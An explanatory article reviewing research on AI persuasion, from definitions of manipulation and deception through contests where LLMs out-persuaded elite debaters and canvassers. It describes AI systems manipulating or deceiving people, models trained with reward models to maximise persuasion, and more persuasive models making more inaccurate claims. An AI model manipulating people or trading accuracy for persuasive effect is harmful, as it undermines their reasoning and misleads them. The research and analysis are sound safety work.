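# The risk of AI that persuades better than any human

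## What it would mean for an AI to out-persuade every human

Superhuman persuasion is the hypothetical ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) to change what people believe, want or do more effectively than the most skilled human persuaders can. People mostly get votes, money and permission by convincing others, so an AI that could out-persuade any human would give great power to whoever directed it. If the AI had aims its developers did not intend, it might use the same ability to pursue those aims. The systems in question today are mostly large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge quantities of text and can converse in ordinary language.

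### Where the worry came from

Before ChatGPT existed, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined software that would take any conclusion and any audience and return the arguments most likely to convince that audience. Once such software existed, he thought, nobody could join a discussion without putting their values at risk. Elsewhere, his list of unusual ways AI could end badly included "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane", where memes are ideas that spread from mind to mind.

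Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020) opens with both remarks, then takes a less alarmed view. He expected the tools to improve gradually, along with defences against them, so that the public's ability to reason together would get worse without collapsing. Still, he gave a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) put the threat at perhaps a tenth the size of the standard alignment worries, but added that the two overlap so much that the comparison is a bit confused.

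The idea of superhuman persuasion reached a wide public on 25 October 2023 through a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In the post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might have "some very strange outcomes". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said events had since proved him right. But the danger it stressed was "understanding" as a business model, and a chatbot can make people feel understood without being more persuasive than the best humans. By October 2025, according to the interview summary in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a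 deliberate takeover.

### Fair and unfair influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This is broader than the usage of writers who reserve the word for honest argument, and narrower than that of writers who extend it to threats. It excludes coercion, such as demanding someone's wallet at gunpoint, because coercion works by taking options away. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition for use in experiments at Google DeepMind.

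Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if that evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who shows a client the medical evidence for exercise, which is rational persuasion, and also shames the client about their body, which is manipulation even if the coach says nothing false. Inventing an alarming test result would be deception, and locking the client in the gym would be coercion.

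As the coach's case suggests, real conversations mix fair and unfair means, which are sometimes hard to tell apart. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, doubt that there is always a clear line between them. Their example is the selective use of facts, where each statement can be checked but the selection is slanted. This is a good reason to have one broad term, since an experimenter who instructs a model to change somebody's mind will get some mixture of tactics and needs a word for all of them.

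The word "deliberately" is harder to apply when the persuader is a machine. Philosophers usually define lying and manipulation by the intentions behind them, and they have not settled whether a language model has intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question with a working definition that counts an output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Jones and Bergen propose a behavioural test for what they call strategic deception, which requires that a model can produce the truth but selectively produces falsehoods when an instruction or a reward favours them. A model that produces falsehoods at random is unreliable but does not meet this requirement.

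*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) drops the requirement that persuasion be intentional, and one of its examples shows why. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and he became convinced that it was sentient. Google did not intend this, so it might not count as persuasion under a definition that requires intent, even though Lemoine's belief changed.

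### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

The difference between fair and unfair means matters because influence can do harm in two ways. Process harm comes from how the influence works. Manipulation damages people's control over their own decisions, whatever they decide. Outcome harm comes from what happens afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, which makes it a *pro tanto* wrong, one that counts against an act even when other considerations outweigh it. If a chatbot frightens a smoker into quitting by inventing a finding on his chest X-ray, it does process harm even though the outcome may be excellent.

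Rational persuasion does no process harm on this account, but it can still lead to harm when someone reasons well from incomplete information. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an AI system that gives good reasons to eat more healthily to someone who then develops an eating disorder. They also describe someone who follows sensible advice to cook a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child has an allergy.

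An AI that out-argued every human might still do process harm, even if it used only arguments. El-Sayed and colleagues count arguments in a language or technical vocabulary the listener cannot follow as manipulation in disguise, not rational persuasion. Scrutiny takes time and knowledge, so the further a persuader gets ahead of its audience, the less of its output the audience can inspect. A very capable system might therefore stop persuading rationally without ever producing a false sentence.

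### Three readings of "beyond the best human"

People often mean different things by superhuman persuasion. The most modest claim is that an AI could beat all the available humans at shifting a stranger's view of a government policy in a 15-minute text chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested roughly this in a series of contests in 2025 and 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They caution that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the humans they recruited, as might a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts.

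It is a much bigger claim that an AI would be better in every setting, at the negotiating table and on television as well as in a chat window. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, offers a scale with four admittedly crude tiers:

- the median human;
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating;
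- the peak human, for instance Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Donald Trump on television;
- the genuinely superhuman, which is meaningfully better than the peak on several important dimensions.

The peak tier combines the strengths of different people. No one person has matched Clinton in a room, Zhou at the negotiating table and Trump on screen. A system that equalled each of them at his own speciality would be unlike any persuader in history, but still not superhuman by Linch's standard. Linch's top tier requires superiority on several dimensions but not all of them, so it is somewhat below "better in every setting".

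How current systems compare with humans depends heavily on what counts as persuasion. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch includes mass persuasion, relationship-building, and changing what people think *others* believe, as when each general comes to expect that all the other generals will back a coup. He excludes crude force and crude payment. He places the AI systems of mid-2026 somewhere between the professional and the peak human in laboratory settings, and between the median human and the professional in the real world. These placements are compatible because the laboratory results mostly come from single text conversations, while the real-world estimate has to cover everything else. That estimate is also much more of a judgement call, and Linch thinks most empirical researchers in the field would rate the systems higher than he does.

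A third claim, which Wei Dai's remark about insanity brings to mind, is that an AI could make almost anyone believe almost anything. This does not follow from the other two. A chess program that beats every grandmaster still cannot win from a hopeless position, and an AI could likewise be a better persuader than any human alive and fail to convince most people that impostors have replaced their families. (Barnes points out that some people do come to believe this after brain damage, but she thinks it much harder to induce a belief of one's own choosing.) Linch says that superhuman persuasion does not require "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack a mind the way malicious code hijacks a computer. And if persuasion is defined as influence that a person could in theory resist, then influence that nobody could resist would no longer be persuasion and would be closer to coercion. People disagree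 about how large the gap is between the best human persuader and that extreme.

Barnes described what would have to happen to the person being persuaded, rather than ranking persuaders. Each of her three tests requires about a 50% chance of success.

| Test | Set-up | What has to happen, with a probability of about 50% | Barnes's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | A person talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like, after a warning that it can fake images and video and may be lying | The person trusts the AI above other sources of information, now and for the next few days | 15% |
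| Companion | A person has free use of an AI persona that its makers have fitted to them | After some months the person has an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, in whatever direction its controller chooses | 30% |
| Assistant | A person has free use of an AI assistant that is reliable on everyday matters they can check | The person turns to it before human friends on matters they cannot check, and lets it filter their news | 30% |

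The last column gives Barnes's probability that what each row describes would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. She called these "very made-up numbers", and they are best read as a ranking.

Only the highly competent persuader seems to need more skill than most humans have, because its target has been warned. The companion needs to be only as persuasive as a charismatic spouse, and the assistant wins trust by being right. The companion and the assistant are alarming because of their scale. A spouse influences one partner, whereas a company could supply millions of people with companions and choose every companion's opinions. Barnes observes that a shortage of personal attention is the main limit on persuasion today. She thinks, and is surely right, that AI systems could have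 a very large effect on opinion without being superhuman persuaders, provided that people spend enough time with them.

### How to measure a persuasive effect

Experiments deal in smaller changes than these. The usual procedure is to ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, then have them talk to a persuader, and then ask again. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 56 among people who talked to a persuasive AI. It would be a mistake to credit the AI with all 16 points, because answers drift a little whenever people answer the same question twice. So the experimenters assign other people at random to a control group, who get no persuasive message, or who chat about something neutral. Suppose their agreement goes from 40 to 42. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

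(56 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 14 percentage points

Hackenburg and colleagues use this method with some refinements. They average three questions to get each person's score, and their control group chats with an AI about a non-political topic. They then fit a statistical model that predicts final agreement from initial agreement, the issue and the group, among other things. The model's estimate of the difference between the groups corresponds to the 14 points, but chance differences in initial agreement affect it less.

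The size of such a number depends on what the AI is compared with. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to a model with people who read one-sided cards, so their results show how much the AI adds to one-sided reading. They also report odds ratios instead of points. If 25 in 100 people switch sides after reading the cards, the odds are 25 to 75, or one third. If 40 in 100 switch after talking to the AI, the odds are 40 to 60, or two thirds. The odds ratio is 2, which sounds as if twice as many people switched, though the share rose by only 15 in every 100.

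An average also doesn't show how opinion change was distributed. An average effect of 14 points could mean that everyone shifted by 14 points, or that 28% of people shifted by 50 and the rest didn't shift at all. These are very different results for a campaign that needs a majority or a fraudster who needs one victim.

A score taken minutes after a conversation also doesn't measure how long the change will last. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested their participants again after five to ten months, an AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect suggests that people had not simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The decline matters less for the companion and the assistant in Barnes's tests, because the person comes back for another conversation before the effect of the last one has worn off.

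Changing people's attitudes is also different from getting them to act. Somebody can agree with a charity's aims without donating, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Some experiments therefore now include a small real decision. Akbulut and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus payment for an invented cause, and told them afterwards that it was invented.

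Strength of conviction is harder to measure. Two people may both move from 40 to 54, though one has really changed their mind and the other will drop the new view at the first objection. Burtell and Woodside borrow a distinction from psychology between an opinion, which is the answer a person usually gives to a question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid something. They think the dangerous effects come mostly from changes in attitude. Barnes makes a related point about beliefs that people profess mainly to show which group they belong to. These are probably easier to change, and changing them matters less.

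Finally, a 14-point gain looks the same on the scale whether it came from good evidence or from frightening people. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure efficacy, which is how far a model's attempts change beliefs or behaviour, separately from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques. In their experiments, higher propensity did not consistently go with higher efficacy.

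## Contests between AI systems and expert human persuaders

Researchers can test whether an AI persuades better than people by giving both the same task and comparing the results. For several years, the two performed about equally well in these tests. The early results provide little evidence about how AI compares with expert persuaders, however, because the human persuaders were mostly ordinary people recruited online. Researchers have since looked for more skilled human persuaders, and the AI systems have also improved.

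### Draws against amateurs

In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparison called *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. For each of 56 claims, three people wrote about 250 words in support, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer, and Anthropic's models wrote on the same claims. Other people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one of the arguments. The human arguments scored highest on average, but their margin over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was small enough to be due to chance. Each generation of Claude had also persuaded better than the one before, so there was little reason to expect human writers to match later models.

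Anthropic's test was undemanding because it used subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Anthropic also acknowledged that experts in persuasion might beat both its writers and its models. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) say that messages written by crowd workers can be of poor quality, and they used messages from professional political consultants as their human standard.

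Someone reading a written message also can't raise an objection and get a reply. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested live debates instead. They gave each of 900 people a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and randomly assigned them a side to argue. The opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the set-ups, the opponent also received six facts about the person, including age, education and political affiliation. The debates lasted about ten minutes, and people rated their agreement with the proposition before and after.

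GPT-4 with the personal facts was more persuasive than human opponents without them, raising the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81%. This means that if one person debates GPT-4 and another debates a human, and one of the two opponents is more persuasive, it will be GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the personal facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 22%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −16% to +77%, so it could have been either less or more persuasive than a human.

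The original article also concluded that the personal facts had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that this conclusion rested on a calculation error. The corrected *P* value for the comparison is 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, though the evidence was thin even at 0.04. GPT-4's advantage over human opponents stands, but the experiment can't show whether personal data was the reason for it.

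Those human opponents also had little reason to try hard, since nobody was paying them to change anyone's mind. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, tested human persuaders who had money at stake. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz they chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they had argued for.

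Because the side each persuader argued was chosen at random, about half of the answers would have matched the persuader's even if nobody had listened. The match rate was 59.9% with human persuaders and 67.5% with Claude. People chose the right answer slightly more often when Claude argued for it than when a human did (88.6% against 85.1%), and the wrong answer much more often (45.7% against 35.4%). People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. That fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 62% when a human did.

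The first version of the quiz study was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The later title narrowed the claim by adding "when", because of new data. Liu and colleagues had run the quiz again with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and found no clear overall difference from the human persuaders of the first experiment (62.6% against 59.3%). DeepSeek was reliably ahead only when it argued for wrong answers. They also found that Claude's lead began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' success stayed level.

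One likely reason is that people noticed when Claude argued for a wrong answer. When quiz takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This is an encouraging sign that people learn to discount an unreliable machine, but the quiz made learning unusually easy. The persuader argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and people could answer some of the questions themselves. Voters who hear arguments about pension policy rarely get such clear evidence that one of them was wrong.

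*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debate experiment and the first version of the quiz. The combined effect, measured as Hedges' *g* (the difference between the AI's average and the humans' average, in standard deviations), was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. That difference is too small to notice, so on average the AI systems and the humans were about equally persuasive.

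That average covers very different contests, however. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in sampling. Their search ended in May 2025, five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most involved a single written message. When they analysed model type, subject and format together, AI did markedly better in live conversation. But the same analysis found the old GPT-3 models more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe given the trend across Anthropic's models. Hölbling and colleagues warn that, with five predictors and only twelve results, the analysis may be fitting noise. Rough parity is a fair verdict on the first generations of chatbots against mostly amateur opponents, but a poor guide to how later systems perform.

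### Better opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), set out to find the best human persuaders they could. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, recording their methods and main analyses before collecting the data.

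Each listener came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, the listener began by rating one of ten statements about British policy. Software then randomly matched the listener with an AI persuader, a human persuader who was logged in at the time, or, for the control group, an AI that held a neutral chat. Nobody told the listeners whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. The two took turns typing for a median of 14 minutes, and the listener then rated the statement again.

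Random matching spreads stubborn and impressionable listeners evenly among the persuaders, apart from chance differences. Subtracting the change measured after a neutral chat removes the effect of spending 15 minutes typing with an attentive partner.

The ten statements concerned familiar national debates, and each named a drawback of the policy it proposed. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy, even though it costs taxpayers money and leaves an unelected head of state. Others concerned immigration, assisted suicide, the state pension age, a ban on social media for under-16s, and the return of objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. These are much less promising subjects for a persuader than the ethics of space exploration, because most British adults have already heard the main arguments.

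Four groups of humans competed on these statements. The table gives the persuasive effect of each group and the AI's lead over it, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Selection | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | A sample of Prolific workers representative of the UK | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
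| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, and bonuses of about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice, after about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, the same prizes, and bonuses of about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, and about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
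| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | £140 an hour and the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters also had the advantage of choosing the ten statements. They used discussion and a vote to pick the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other human group had to use their choices. Their bonus was £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater who matched the AI would have earned about £15 a conversation.

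The AI side consisted of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models also had help, because the researchers told them all to rely on facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in their earlier research. The humans started without that instruction.

### The size of the AI's lead

The AI's persuasive effect was about 12.9 points. The debaters' effect was nearly twice that of the random laypeople, so selection, money and preparation all seem to have helped, but it was still less than two thirds of the AI's. The confidence interval for the AI's lead over the debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points, so luck is a poor explanation. The AI was ahead on all ten statements, and no human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

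In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, slightly more listeners dropped out after talking to humans than after talking to the AI. This could have inflated the AI's lead if the extra dropouts were people the humans had persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the lead under the least favourable assumptions about the missing people, and it remained above zero.

The canvassers had by far the most experience and the highest hourly pay, yet they did no better than the amateurs who had come through the tournament. Their skill may depend on reading people's faces on the doorstep, which they couldn't do in a typed conversation. Asking for money may also require different skills from arguing about protest laws. Their long careers in persuasion gave them no advantage here, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that some other profession would have won.

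A difference of five or six points can mean that many more people change sides. Of the listeners who had opposed a statement, 48% came to agree with it after talking to the AI for a quarter of an hour, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans. This measure matters to campaigns, which care about which side people end up on, but it includes some small changes, because someone who starts just below the middle of the scale needs to move only a few points to count.

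### Coaching the debaters

The debaters might have been able to learn from the AI that beat them, as chess players have learned from chess programs. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment with a coaching tool that Hackenburg and colleagues had built around the AI. They could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations, see how far each listener's views had shifted, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. They used the tool for two four-hour sessions and then argued for the same statements again.

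After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more checkable facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which might be chance. They scored 9.7 points, the highest of any human group but still 4.1 points below the AI in the same experiment. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed.

The coaching result is weaker evidence than the contests. The researchers compared the same debaters before and after coaching, with no uncoached group that also returned for a second attempt, so the effect of coaching can't be separated from the effects of extra practice and of who chose to return. Eight hours is also very little training. Before the coaching, the debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were, and the tournament winners had learned only whether they had advanced to the next round. Few people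 become skilled with so little training and feedback. The experiment makes it unlikely that human persuaders can catch up after a few hours of coaching, but a year of practice with a score after every conversation might produce a better persuader than any of those tested.

### Real money

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave listeners a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They chose this charity to suit the human persuaders, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

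Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 points of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. One point is a penny, so the average listener gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and about 7p more after talking to a professional fundraiser. The June 2026 version of the paper put the AI's lead at 10.8 points instead of 14.7, and commentary from that summer uses the lower figure. Listeners also found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. This is some evidence against the view that human warmth can make up for a machine's command of the facts, although warmth is hard to convey in a text chat.

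This is the best evidence so far that the AI's advantage extends beyond opinions to behaviour, but the sacrifice was extremely small. Listeners gave up some of a £1 bonus they had held for a few minutes. By the firm's own figures, its Save the Children donors had given about £36 each of their own money. Persuading a stranger to give that much may require different skills, and nobody has yet tested AI against the canvassers at this harder task.

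### Several months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all their listeners to a follow-up survey. The typical listener had last discussed the statement ten months earlier in the debaters' experiments and five months earlier in the canvassers' experiment. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The listeners from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

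About 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. Both remainders are so small that I would not put much weight on the ratio as evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, which covers only the people who chose to answer. It also has only one date for each experiment, so it can't show whether most of the effect faded within a week or lasted for months. That matters a lot to anyone who needs people to stay convinced only until the next day, such as a campaigner on the eve of a vote.

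### What kind of contest it was

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) comes closest to independent confirmation. In August 2025, the study compared conversations with four new models to a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The subject was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by an average of 20.3. An earlier, similar experiment with an older Claude model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer models therefore seem to be more persuasive, rather than just favoured by one team's set-up.

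Chen and colleagues compared conversations with an AI to a one-minute video advertisement, not to conversations with a human. The video contained much less persuasive material than a typical conversation, which lasted seven turns and included about 600 words from the chatbot. The experiment shows that a conversation with a current model can persuade people more than an advertisement does, but it can't show that the model is more persuasive than a human.

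The rules of the contests that matched AI with human experts probably put the humans at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. They therefore had to write every message from scratch, against an AI that produces several paragraphs almost instantly. Professional campaign workers who text voters can paste in answers they prepared weeks earlier. The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when it had to write at their pace, so a debater with good prepared paragraphs might have come much closer to matching it.

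It is unclear whether the human experts would have won if they had spoken instead of typed. The researchers cite earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, and in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These findings make it less likely that the text format hid a large human advantage. But the studies did not include an AI opponent, and video and sound are not the only differences between a text chat and a courtroom or negotiation.

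The listeners had signed up for a study, earned about £12 an hour, and agreed to talk with a stranger, so they gave the persuader a hearing that most strangers would not. This helped the humans as much as the AI, so it doesn't undermine the ranking, but the 12.9 points show only what an AI can do once it has somebody's attention. The persuaders were also strangers to the listeners. People take advice from a doctor or an old friend partly because of who is giving it, and the experiments removed that advantage by design.

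On Linch's scale, the AI has beaten good professionals and very good amateurs at one task. No politicians, salespeople or negotiators took part, so it has not yet competed against people at the peak of the scale. How much this gap matters is a judgement call. World champion debaters are about as good as anyone at making policy arguments, so it would be surprising if a politician easily beat the AI at making them in writing, but much less surprising if a great salesperson beat it at selling a house.

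The team has published the data behind its results and 24 example conversations, so outsiders can check some of the work. It has withheld the remaining transcripts, partly because they contain personal details and partly because transcripts labeled with how much each listener was persuaded could help somebody train a more persuasive model. The second reason is sensible, but withholding the transcripts prevents other researchers from examining most of what the two sides wrote.

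Commentators on the June version disagreed less about the numbers than about what they mean. In *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark called the results definitive for text-based persuasion and concluded that whoever controls such systems could change society. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reported the calmer view of the psychologist Tom Stafford that persuasion by facts is "good news for human reasonableness, not bad".

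Stafford had set out the argument at more length in *Language models are persuasive* in December 2025, responding to two earlier studies. He held that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and have no magic words. He saw their ability to hold so many conversations at once as the new development. He added that anyone an AI persuades in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, and that people will stop trusting models that prove unreliable.

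In later contests, held as short text conversations about policy, models beat the best humans that a well-funded team could recruit, so Stafford's view that they were nowhere near superhuman persuasion is out of date. His point about the means of persuasion still holds, since nothing in the contests suggests that the AI used a kind of influence unknown to human debaters. That is reassuring only if the facts it presented were true and fairly chosen. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were far less accurate than the humans they beat.

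## What makes a conversation with an AI persuasive

All the AI models in the policy contests had the same instruction to rely on facts and evidence, so researchers can't tell from the results how much of the models' lead came from that instruction and how much from the models. To separate the causes, researchers need to vary one thing at a time, such as the model's size, training, instructions or knowledge of the listener, then check how the text changes and whether the listener's response changes with it.

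### Size, training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that used 19 models and 707 political issues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part. A typical participant talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a position fixed in advance. The researchers randomly assigned which model each person got, what instructions it had, and whether it had any information about them.

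AI was more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 had a persuasive effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 3.6. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the persuasive effect. The right-hand column gives the effect without the change, with figures mostly from the version of the paper published in *Science*.

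| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Training for persuasion with a reward model: open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Training for persuasion with a reward model: commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
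| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The link between size and persuasiveness was clearest among open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers had trained these for conversation in the same way, so size was the main difference between them. Among commercial models, the link was too weak to tell from chance. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, though both are probably much larger. It was also more persuasive than the older GPT-4o, which was probably the same size, so the improvement most likely came from further training by OpenAI. OpenAI keeps the details of that training private, so outsiders can't tell which part of it mattered.

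The researchers also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. The first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.3 points, which may be due to chance. The second used a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's view. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

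The model's instructions were the easiest thing to change. The researchers compared eight, including a basic one to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own views before arguing, worked less well than the basic instruction. The second technique, called deep canvassing, has worked for human campaigners going door to door.

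### More claims, and less accurate ones

The more persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims. The researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

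Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. That leaves room for other causes. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model must also have picked replies that were better in some other way, such as having more relevant claims or clearer wording.

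Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, that share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% under other instructions. Its claims were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those of the older, less persuasive version.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of AI model, training, instruction and personal information. These had an effect of 15.9 points and contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions. The false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

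### Slowing the AI to human speed

The later contests with expert debaters provide more direct evidence. The debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about as much.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing their word limits. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day:

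target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the data already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 61 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half is (51 − 30.5) / 0.5, or 41 words. That would bring its overall average to 51. The models ended up averaging 55 words and 92 seconds a message.

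At that pace the AI lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and tied with the coached debaters. Its conversations ran to as many turns as before, so the loss can't be due to people leaving earlier. But the conversations contained about 12 claims instead of 37. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much, and they found it more human.

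The number of claims also correlated with persuasive effect across the 13 experimental conditions, human and AI, with an *R*² of 0.89. This means that predicting each condition's effect from its number of claims, using the line that best fits the data, gives squared errors that add up to 89% less than those from guessing the overall average every time. The relationship was equally close among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone, so it doesn't merely reflect AI making more claims and also persuading more.

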